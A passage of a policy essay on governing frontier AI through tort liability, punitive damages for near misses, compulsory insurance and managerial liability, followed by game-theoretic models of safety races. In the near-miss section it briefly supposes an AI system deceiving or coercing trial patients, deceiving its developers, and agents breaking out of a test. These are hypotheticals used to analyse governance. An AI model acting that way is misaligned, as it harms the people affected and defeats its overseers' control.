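Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can influence even a developer that feels no duty to anyone and could easily replace its staff. It makes the developer pay for harm to strangers, which gives it a selfish reason to prevent any injury that is cheaper to prevent than to compensate. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), considers this the most direct answer to the main problem with frontier AI. (Tort law lets injured people sue for damages.) However, courts could not collect the damages for the worst accidents.

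### How much care the law demands

In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, who might have saved it, had been ashore for 21 hours. When the case reached Judge Learned Hand in 1947, he had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that people owe a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

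B < P × L

Suppose extra testing would cost an AI company 3 million dollars and make a 500-million-dollar accident one percentage point less likely. The testing would prevent 5 million dollars of expected harm, so the company would be at fault for skipping it. If the testing cost 8 million dollars, the company would not be at fault.

Hand's formula belongs to the law of negligence, under which a company pays for harm only if it failed to take the care it owed. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. A company that can afford the damages would pay for the 3-million-dollar testing under either rule. If the product could still cause harm after testing, a strictly liable company would have to pay for that harm and might cancel the release because of the risk, while under negligence the victims would bear the loss.

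Weil favours strict liability for frontier AI. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that under negligence, victims have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and American law does not count deciding not to build the system as one. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and carry large risks even when people are careful. His examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* include blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Using a chatbot is too common to qualify, so a court would have to define the activity narrowly, as training or deploying systems that nobody can reliably predict or control.

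One objection is that a developer charged for all of the harm its systems cause but paid for only some of their benefit to society might abandon worthwhile products. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil holds that developers and their customers already capture most of the benefit. That is plausible for a coding assistant but less so for a system that helps cure a disease.

### Harm larger than the company

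Both rules give a company much less reason to be careful when the harm would exceed what it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) pointed out that someone with 30,000 dollars treats a liability of 100,000 dollars the same as one of 30,000, because nobody can collect the rest.

Suppose a developer worth 1 trillion dollars is about to release a system that has a 1 per cent chance of doing 50 trillion dollars of harm. The expected harm is 500 billion dollars, so under Hand's formula the developer has a duty to spend 20 billion on a precaution that would remove the risk. But the developer can lose at most its 1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only 10 billion. A selfish developer would keep the 20 billion and take the risk, even if the law made it liable for all the harm.

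In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss an accident would cause. Under strict liability, an uninsured company that has assets A and cares only about its expected wealth minimises x + p(x)A instead. In the example, A is a fiftieth of L, so the company takes into account only 2 per cent of the expected loss.

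Shavell also found that negligence suffers less from this problem than strict liability. If the developer could halve the risk for 6 billion dollars, it would refuse under strict liability, because its own expected loss would fall only from 10 billion to 5 billion. Under negligence, it would agree if a court accepted that measure as sufficient care, because it would then escape liability and save 10 billion. This counts against Weil's preference for strict liability, though perhaps not by much, because courts, like licensing boards, would have no agreed standard of care to apply.

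Companies can also limit how much they could lose in a lawsuit. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. An AI company might similarly place its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets, unless courts were willing to hold the parent company liable.

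Extinction is the extreme case of a harm that legal liability cannot deter, because no court, claimant or company would be left. A developer that cared only about having to pay damages would therefore treat a 20 per cent chance of extinction the same as no chance.

### Charging for near misses

Weil's answer is to make companies pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals that a larger one was possible. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces some patients, who fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky that a misaligned system revealed itself in such a limited way. Weil would have the court add punitive damages, meaning a sum on top of compensation, to reflect the disaster that could have happened. Each patient's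 share would be

S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. Cₚ is the patient's compensation, and Cₜ is the total expected harm that courts could compensate. Eₚ measures how much precautions against the patient's injury would also reduce the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the danger, and 0.2 if they would reduce the danger by only 10 per cent. Eₐ is the average of this measure across all compensable harm.

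Weil supposes that the system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth 10 million dollars, the expected harm from that risk, N, is 80 billion dollars. A patient who suffered a tenth of the compensable harm, and whose injury had an average link to the larger danger, would receive 8 billion dollars.

Current American law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The size of the award is also a problem. If the patient's own losses were 10 million dollars, the award would be 800 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards beyond a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. But in 1993 it had upheld an award of 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme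 could have done much more harm than it did. Weil thinks courts have the power to adopt his proposal but that legislatures are more likely to do so. Legislatures could also announce the rule before the first accident, when it would do the most good.

Another difficulty is that a warning may never come. Weil wants a developer to expect to pay about as much as the harm it expects to cause. If a system has only a one-in-ten chance of leading to a lawsuit before it causes a catastrophe, an 80-billion-dollar award costs the developer 8 billion dollars in expectation, a tenth of what Weil wants. The award would have to be 800 billion dollars, which is most of what a trillion-dollar company owns. For a 1 per cent risk of extinction, it would have to be 8,000 trillion dollars.

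Yet the threat of liability could be very useful even when the company could not pay in full, because it could also be sued over near misses, which are more likely than catastrophes. In the earlier example, the developer refused to spend 20 billion dollars on a precaution because it had only a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. If it also had a 10 per cent chance of losing everything in a lawsuit over a smaller accident, it would expect to lose about 100 billion, and it would pay for a precaution that prevented both.

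The same threat gives developers a reason to prevent the smaller injuries that serve as warnings without removing the larger danger. A company might train its system never to deceive a patient and leave it just as willing to deceive its developers about something more important. Weil acknowledges this problem and answers it with the elasticity terms, which give the most weight to the injuries most closely linked to the larger risk. But a company that had eliminated all the smaller injuries would pay nothing under the formula, because there would be no victim to sue it. A company might also hide its near misses, and with them the information the proposal depends on. In *The limits of liability*, Weil accepts that liability works badly against disasters that give no warning.

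Courts would also need to give N a credible value. Weil hopes technical researchers could estimate, for each path to disaster, whether the system is capable of taking it and how likely it would be to do so. Such an estimate can change greatly with small changes to its inputs, which each side would hire an expert to choose. Even so, a rough estimate could be better than current practice, which in effect sets N at zero.

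### Insurers as gatekeepers

Weil would also require companies to carry liability insurance before they train or deploy advanced systems, with more coverage for systems that have more dangerous capabilities. This could restrain even companies that are too optimistic to worry about damages, because they would have to convince an insurer, who would lose money if they were wrong.

The law would have to compel developers to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with 30,000 dollars who insured against a liability of 100,000 would spend 70 per cent of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For a developer worth a trillion dollars and facing 50 trillion of harm, the share would be 98 per cent. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that compulsory insurance also depends on liability, because an insurer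 has nothing to charge for if its customer would owe nothing.

Whether insurance makes a company more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell describes an electricity company worth 200 million dollars that has to insure its nuclear plant for 1 billion. If the insurer can check how well the company trains its operators, it can charge less for better training, and the company will train them properly. Otherwise, the company has less reason to pay for training than it did when its own 200 million was at stake. In the model, a company that must buy full cover from an insurer who observes nothing takes no care.

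A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets before they start. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can keep out companies that should take part. In AI, a requirement of $50 trillion would amount to a ban, and one of $500 billion would protect the largest developers from competition while leaving most of the harm uncovered.

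Experience with cyber insurance suggests that insurers would see little of how careful AI developers are. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), insurers judged their customers' security with long questionnaires that missed important technical details. They based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. They had little data because most victims did not have to report attacks. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Some of the lawyers insurers supplied after an attack preferred not to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the information came out in court.

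A more general reason for doubt is that insurance gives customers less reason to be careful, and much of insurers' safety work only offsets this effect. Suppose a company lets its yearly risk of an accident rise from 2 to 3 per cent because it is insured, and the insurer's inspections bring the risk back down to 2.2 per cent. The company is still more dangerous than it was without insurance.

The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* defends insurers on the grounds that government regulators usually have no better information and are not paid for performance. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, takes a middle position, asking when the benefit of insurance exceeds the temptation to carelessness it creates. He expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that harm third parties, because customers already punish companies for faulty products.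 He also thinks the usual insurance market would fail, since competing insurers can win business by scrutinising developers less. He therefore proposes a compulsory scheme limited to catastrophic risks, preferably run by a single specialised insurer that the major developers own together. The scheme would bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries.

This would give the developers something like the shared insurer behind the nuclear operators' institute, and it answers part of the cyber objection. An insurer with five customers could send engineers to each one, unlike an insurer with fifty thousand. The developers' insurer would still lack data on catastrophes, and the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although the company did not fund his research.

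Trout had earlier used nuclear power as a model in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). American nuclear operators must carry about 500 million dollars of insurance for each site and share the cost of a larger accident, up to roughly 16 billion dollars in total. The law relieves them of liability above that limit. The scheme has helped to pay for inspections, but its cover could fall far short of the damage from a major accident. The Fukushima accident of 2011 cost Japan well over 100 billion dollars. No plausible fund could cover 50 trillion, so requiring full cover would also amount to a ban.

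Insurers have so far shown mixed enthusiasm for covering AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. It finds that insurers explicitly cover some AI losses, exclude others, and leave some to older policies that do not mention AI. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that some major insurers are starting to exclude AI risks while start-ups and specialists enter the market.

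*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds to cover part of the gap. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. The bonds bring in capital from outside the insurance industry, and the interest investors demand gives a public estimate of the risk. But investors would probably ignore any disaster bad enough to destroy the financial system, because they would lose their money whether or not they had bought the bond.

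### Making managers personally liable

A manager can take a risk that ruins the company and still keep a personal fortune. Shavell therefore considers extending liability to other people who can control what a company does, and criminal penalties for people whom losing money would not deter. Managers own much less than their companies, so making them pay damages would add little to victims' compensation. But it would affect the person who makes the decision, as long as the company does not promise to reimburse that person.

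Prosecutors have used criminal law against a chief executive for carelessness. In 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A jury later convicted Don Blankenship, who had run the company, of conspiring to violate safety standards, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison. Prosecutors can bring such charges for breaking a safety rule even if nobody has died.

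Legal liability needs a clear rule to break, which AI mostly lacks. A penalty for ignoring known dangers could also encourage managers not to ask about them. American law dealt with a similar temptation in accounting by requiring chief executives, from 2002, to certify their companies' financial reports personally. Requiring AI companies' chief executives to certify before a launch that they had read the safety tests would make it harder for them to claim ignorance, although they might still read the tests optimistically.

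### Doctors and oil tankers

The theory predicts that people take more care when they face greater liability for carelessness. Medicine is the best-studied case, because American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times, which lets researchers compare patients' outcomes. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 such studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020). Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between deaths and the threat of liability, and the other five found only limited evidence of one.

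Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) compares American soldiers on active duty, who cannot sue over their treatment in military hospitals, with members of their families, who can. When patients could not sue, hospitals spent about 5 per cent less on inpatient care, with no measurable harm to the patients. In this case liability seems to have led hospitals to provide extra treatment without making patients healthier.

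Other results favour deterrence. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Preventable complications became more common in those states' hospitals than in comparison states. Malpractice law may prevent some errors without changing the number of deaths much, since most errors do not kill anyone.

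The effect might be weak in medicine because doctors carry insurance whose price often depends more on their specialty than on their own record, and because few victims sue. A large study of New York hospitals in 1984 found that fewer than 2 per cent of negligent injuries led to a claim. A frontier developer would find a major accident harder to hide, and it has more to lose than one doctor. But victims may not always know that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff note that if a criminal uses a model to write malware, the victim and its insurer may never find out.

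Oil tankers are a closer comparison, because a few large companies can do great damage to strangers in a single accident. After the Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act raised the limit on a large tanker's liability from 150 to 1,200 dollars per gross ton, so the limit for a 100,000-ton ship rose from 15 million to 120 million dollars. The limit did not apply if the owner had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule. The act also required owners to prove that they could pay.

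Large tanker spills became much rarer in American waters in the following decade. The same act also required double hulls and spill response plans, so liability does not explain the whole decline. But shipowners had until 2015 to replace the last single-hulled tankers, and the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) listed owners' greater awareness of the financial consequences of spills among the reasons for the early improvement.

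Most of the worldwide fall in large tanker spills came before 1990, which makes the act look less impressive. The International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation counted about 25 large spills a year in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s and 8 in the 1990s. Liability probably helped alongside technical rules. Tanker owners also knew which precautions worked, such as better navigation and stronger hulls, and AI developers have much less of that knowledge.

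### When a fine becomes a price

A financial penalty can also make people less careful. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied parents who arrived late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For four weeks they only counted late arrivals. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about 2.70 dollars, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. After twelve weeks the centres abolished the fine. The average number of late pick-ups per centre each week was as follows:

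| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine roughly doubled lateness, and abolishing it did not reverse the increase. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence of lateness was 10 shekels. Before, they did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and a manager might even have excluded their child.

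The pair got a similar result in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), which also lasted several months and covered ten centres. But the effect does not appear everywhere. In online surveys, people presented with a hypothetical day-care fine said they would be late less often. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced real fines in 2013, and late pick-ups at its 32 centres fell from about 159 to 96 a month. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, attribute the difference to three features of the French scheme: the town consulted parents first, explained the trouble that lateness caused staff, and set fines that rose with the delay and the family's income, with exclusion as a last resort. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

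Laws can also strengthen norms. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, ran experiments with 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China, using actions for which the law sets a threshold. They found that the law itself influenced what people considered socially acceptable.

The effect of a legal penalty on AI developers' sense of duty probably depends on its size and meaning. A small fixed penalty resembles the one in Haifa. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, California caps fines at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is equivalent to a 30-cent fine for a household worth $300,000. A negligence verdict carries blame as well as a cost, so companies seem less likely to treat it as the price of being reckless. Strict liability carries less blame, because even a careful company has to pay.

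Putting a price on harm does little damage if the price is right, because a company that pays in full for every injury has the correct incentive even if it feels no remorse. For catastrophic risks the price is far too low, and a developer that came to think of damages as all it owed would give the danger far too little weight. Liability for these risks is therefore safer when combined with a penalty that a company cannot avoid by paying, such as losing permission to operate.

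### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims can ask a court to order a company to disclose evidence. If a system's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect when the evidence shows it is likely. The directive also no longer lets countries cap a manufacturer's total liability.

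The directive has serious gaps for catastrophic risk. A model that a company uses only on its own code is not on the market, so the directive would not cover an accident during internal deployment. A manufacturer can also usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and hidden misalignment might be such a defect. Even if the directive had no gaps, victims could recover no more than the company owned.

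The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims who sue on the basis of fault. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product liability rules therefore depend mainly on national law.

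In the United States, liability is mostly a matter of state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This would matter in a catastrophe, because the developer of a misaligned system could otherwise use the system's independence as an excuse. The rule does not create strict liability, and victims still have to prove the rest of their case. California's frontier AI law relies more on reporting than on damages. Schwarcz and Wolff approve of this because records of accidents would help both regulators and insurers.

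Congress could override state law, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot abolish a state's tort law, but a federal statute could. If the statute replaced only the states' safety rules, victims could still sue under ordinary tort law. If it also barred lawsuits against developers that met a federal standard, it would remove their financial reason to do more than the standard required.

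The leading injury cases concern chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of Character.AI's chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the chatbot was a defective product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question. Reti and Weil report that seven families sued AI developers in November 2025 over chatbots that the families say caused psychosis or encouraged suicide.

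Lawsuits can already cost AI companies very large sums. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. Copyright law made this easier by setting damages per work, and the books were easy to count. The chatbot cases could give companies a similar reason to protect vulnerable users. But the injuries in those cases would have a low elasticity in Weil's formula, because changes that make a chatbot safer for a suicidal teenager would do little to stop a swarm of agents from breaking out of a test.

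## Whether careful dispositions survive competition

A company that tests its models thoroughly, whether from conscience or fear of lawsuits, still has to compete with companies that test less. If the extra testing slows it down, it may fall behind, and other companies will then build the most powerful systems. Whether that happens depends on how competitors respond to one another, and researchers have built several models of this competition.

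### How enmity limits safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and otherwise a disaster.

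Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − D, which is then roughly its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). The follower therefore leaves the leader alone as long as

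s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, or s ≤ D/e.

If the leader takes more care than this, the follower cuts its own precautions to get ahead, the leader cuts some in reply, and so on until the leader's safety is down to D/e. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from how the teams feel about each other's success.

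Enmity is itself a disposition. It depends partly on how much a team wants the money and credit and on what it believes a rival would do with a powerful AI. The distrust Häggström describes among the founders of the leading companies is enmity in this sense.

A team's enmity also depends on how bad it thinks a disaster would be. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's at 50 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is the gap between its own success and its rival's, divided by the gap between its own success and a disaster, which is 50/100, or 0.5. If it comes to value a disaster at −100, the first gap is still 50 but the second grows to 200, so its enmity falls to 0.25. If both teams changed their minds in this way, without coming to like each other any better, the chance of disaster in the table would fall from 60 to 20 per cent.

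Lowering the leader's enmity alone would not raise its safety level here. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the follower's. If the leader's enmity fell to 0.25 while the follower's stayed at 1, the leader still could not raise its safety level above 0.2 without the follower overtaking it.

### More teams and more knowledge

The number of teams and what they know also affect the danger. In the model, capabilities vary evenly between 0 and μ, so a larger μ makes skill more important than cutting corners. With μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

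| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

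Surprisingly, knowing about rivals' progress is dangerous in the model, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions. This seems to count against publishing test results or letting outsiders report on what a company has built. But the model leaves out a benefit of this openness. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot use what it knows to check whether a rival is keeping a promise.

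### Students of the race, playing for a prize

People may not behave as the models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In the end 340 people completed the experiment. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half. Unsafe development also paid more immediately:

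| Player's choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it. A winner who had played unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

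*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier model that suggests how these groups might differ. It covers races where the final prize far outweighs what players earn along the way and unsafe development is s times as fast as safe development. Once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, everyone does better if all play safe, but players who copy whoever is doing best turn to safety only when it exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. At a 60 per cent risk, these players would therefore race even though they would all do better playing safe, while at 90 per cent they would play safe.

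Players often chose unsafe development even when the risk was 90 per cent, and the 60 and 90 per cent groups did not differ significantly. Players' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour. Neither result matched the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. The level of risk did matter, though, because the 10 per cent group, which they added later, played unsafe somewhat more often than the others.

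The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just played unsafe, the player's odds of doing the same were more than twice as high. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of unsafe play, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe, being ahead was not linked to lower odds of unsafe play. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them.

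The rules help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always played safe would get 59 each. A player who made one unsafe choice against a rival who always played safe would win the whole prize while facing only a ninth of the maximum risk. Even in the most dangerous group, that player would have a 10 per cent chance of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99. A player only had to be slightly less careful than the rival to win, much like the follower in the race model.

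Companies may not behave in the same way. The players were strangers in a short game, whereas an AI company has a board, lawyers and safety staff who can object, and its managers have met their rivals. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who suffered it, and the loser of the race never suffered one. A real catastrophe would hurt the loser and everyone else too, which should make people more careful if they care about others. The tendency to copy a rival's last move is the finding most likely to apply to companies, because people do the same in many other repeated games. It can also promote safety, since players whose rivals had just played safe were more likely to play safe themselves.

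### One careful company or three

How much one company can achieve alone is the subject of part of Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three laboratories divide their computing power between customers, safety research and making their AI more capable. They compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would ruin them all. Delay gives safety research time to catch up, so the question is how much risk a month's delay has to remove before a laboratory will accept it. For a laboratory in a race, the answer is

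Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is r multiplied by N because each laboratory ignores the damage its own risk-taking would do to the others. The second is the business it hopes to take from them. A rule that bound all the laboratories would make a month's delay worthwhile whenever it removed more than r. Gan measures risk here as cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. With his figures, a month's delay has to lower it by 0.083 for a racing laboratory and by only 0.0025 under the common rule. When the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a fall of 0.083 in cumulative hazard lowers that chance by about 2 percentage points.

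| What the three laboratories do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All race | 75% |
| One adopts the pace of the common rule, and the others respond | 57% |
| All compete, but each counts the full risk its own work adds for the industry | 33% |
| All follow the common rule | 6% |

If only one laboratory holds back, it achieves about a quarter of what the common rule does. Its rivals slow down a little in this example, but they might speed up if the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the business.

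The third row is closest to a change in dispositions. Each laboratory still wants to win, but treats danger to its rivals as seriously as danger to itself. This achieves about 60 per cent of the common rule's reduction without any agreement. If racing starts with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, it achieves about 80 per cent. A laboratory that also counted the danger to the public, which the model leaves out, would presumably go even slower.

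These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also sets the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on making AI more capable, so he assumes much of the prize's importance from the start. The comparison between one laboratory and three is more reliable than any single number.

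### Trust between careful rivals

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why two companies might not stop even when both would prefer to.

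In one model, two companies each develop a technology until they stop for good, and further development by either risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop, because the first to stop knows the second will follow. If each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues, and both may keep developing until disaster strikes.

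Even a careful company has to consider whether its rival might be a type that never stops. In a simplified version of the model, the outcome depends on how likely each company thinks this is. When trust is low, two companies race to disaster even though both would have been willing to stop. When trust is moderate, they might either stop at once or never stop. When trust is high, they are very unlikely to race forever. Careful dispositions are therefore not enough unless rivals also believe in them.

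A company that can quickly find out that its rival has stopped loses less by waiting for the rival to go first, so both may wait. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have been possible, although much faster detection makes it possible again.

The same pair's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets companies slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and the risk begins when the more advanced company gets ahead of it. Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. What the companies do depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

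| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing, or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety |

In the middle range, two identical companies can end up with either outcome, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, keeping pace with safety would be worth about 16 per cent more to each company than racing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5 per cent compared with racing immediately. A purely selfish leader would refuse that loss, but one that cared even slightly about people outside the company might accept it. Their model leaves out such concern, and Fudenberg and Koh note that including it would make restraint easier to sustain.

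Restraint is harder when companies can see only the models their rivals have released, because one company can build a large secret lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range, restraint then lasts only if the rival discovers the lead soon enough. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing that a rival is close behind can make a company reckless. Here, companies can respond to what they learn, so knowing that a rival has slowed down can make a company more willing to do the same.

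### A dropped pledge, an essay and an accord

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened the most demanding promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

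This is close to the rule s = D/e, in which the size of a leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose. It is good evidence that competition can weaken a careful disposition, because Anthropic's safety framework had scored higher than any other company's. A defender could reply that pausing alone would have handed the lead to someone worse, and that dropping a promise is more honest than keeping it in writing and breaking it later. Even so, the new condition gives little protection when the leading companies are close together. If three companies each make a promise like this and none has a significant lead, none has to pause. Dropping the promise may also have made rivals trust Anthropic less, and judging by the models, it would need that trust for any joint slowdown.

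Seven months later, Amodei called for a joint slowdown himself. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI. Hassabis also expressed support. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to his company's decision to delay a model.

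Anthropic committed on its own only to the first of Amodei's three steps, evaluators, which are the easiest for one company to adopt alone because they need not slow its research. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who suspect that government involvement in pacing would mainly protect established companies and their profits. The suspicion is reasonable, since a limit on speed would benefit whoever was ahead when it began. That is a reason to look closely at who writes the limit, but it does not reduce the shared danger.

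On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to have controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not mention how fast companies develop AI.

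Gan therefore expects the audits to leave the race as fast as before. At best, they might lead companies to do more safety research. If every laboratory in his model raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The laboratories would offset part of the benefit by racing faster in response. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 per cent.

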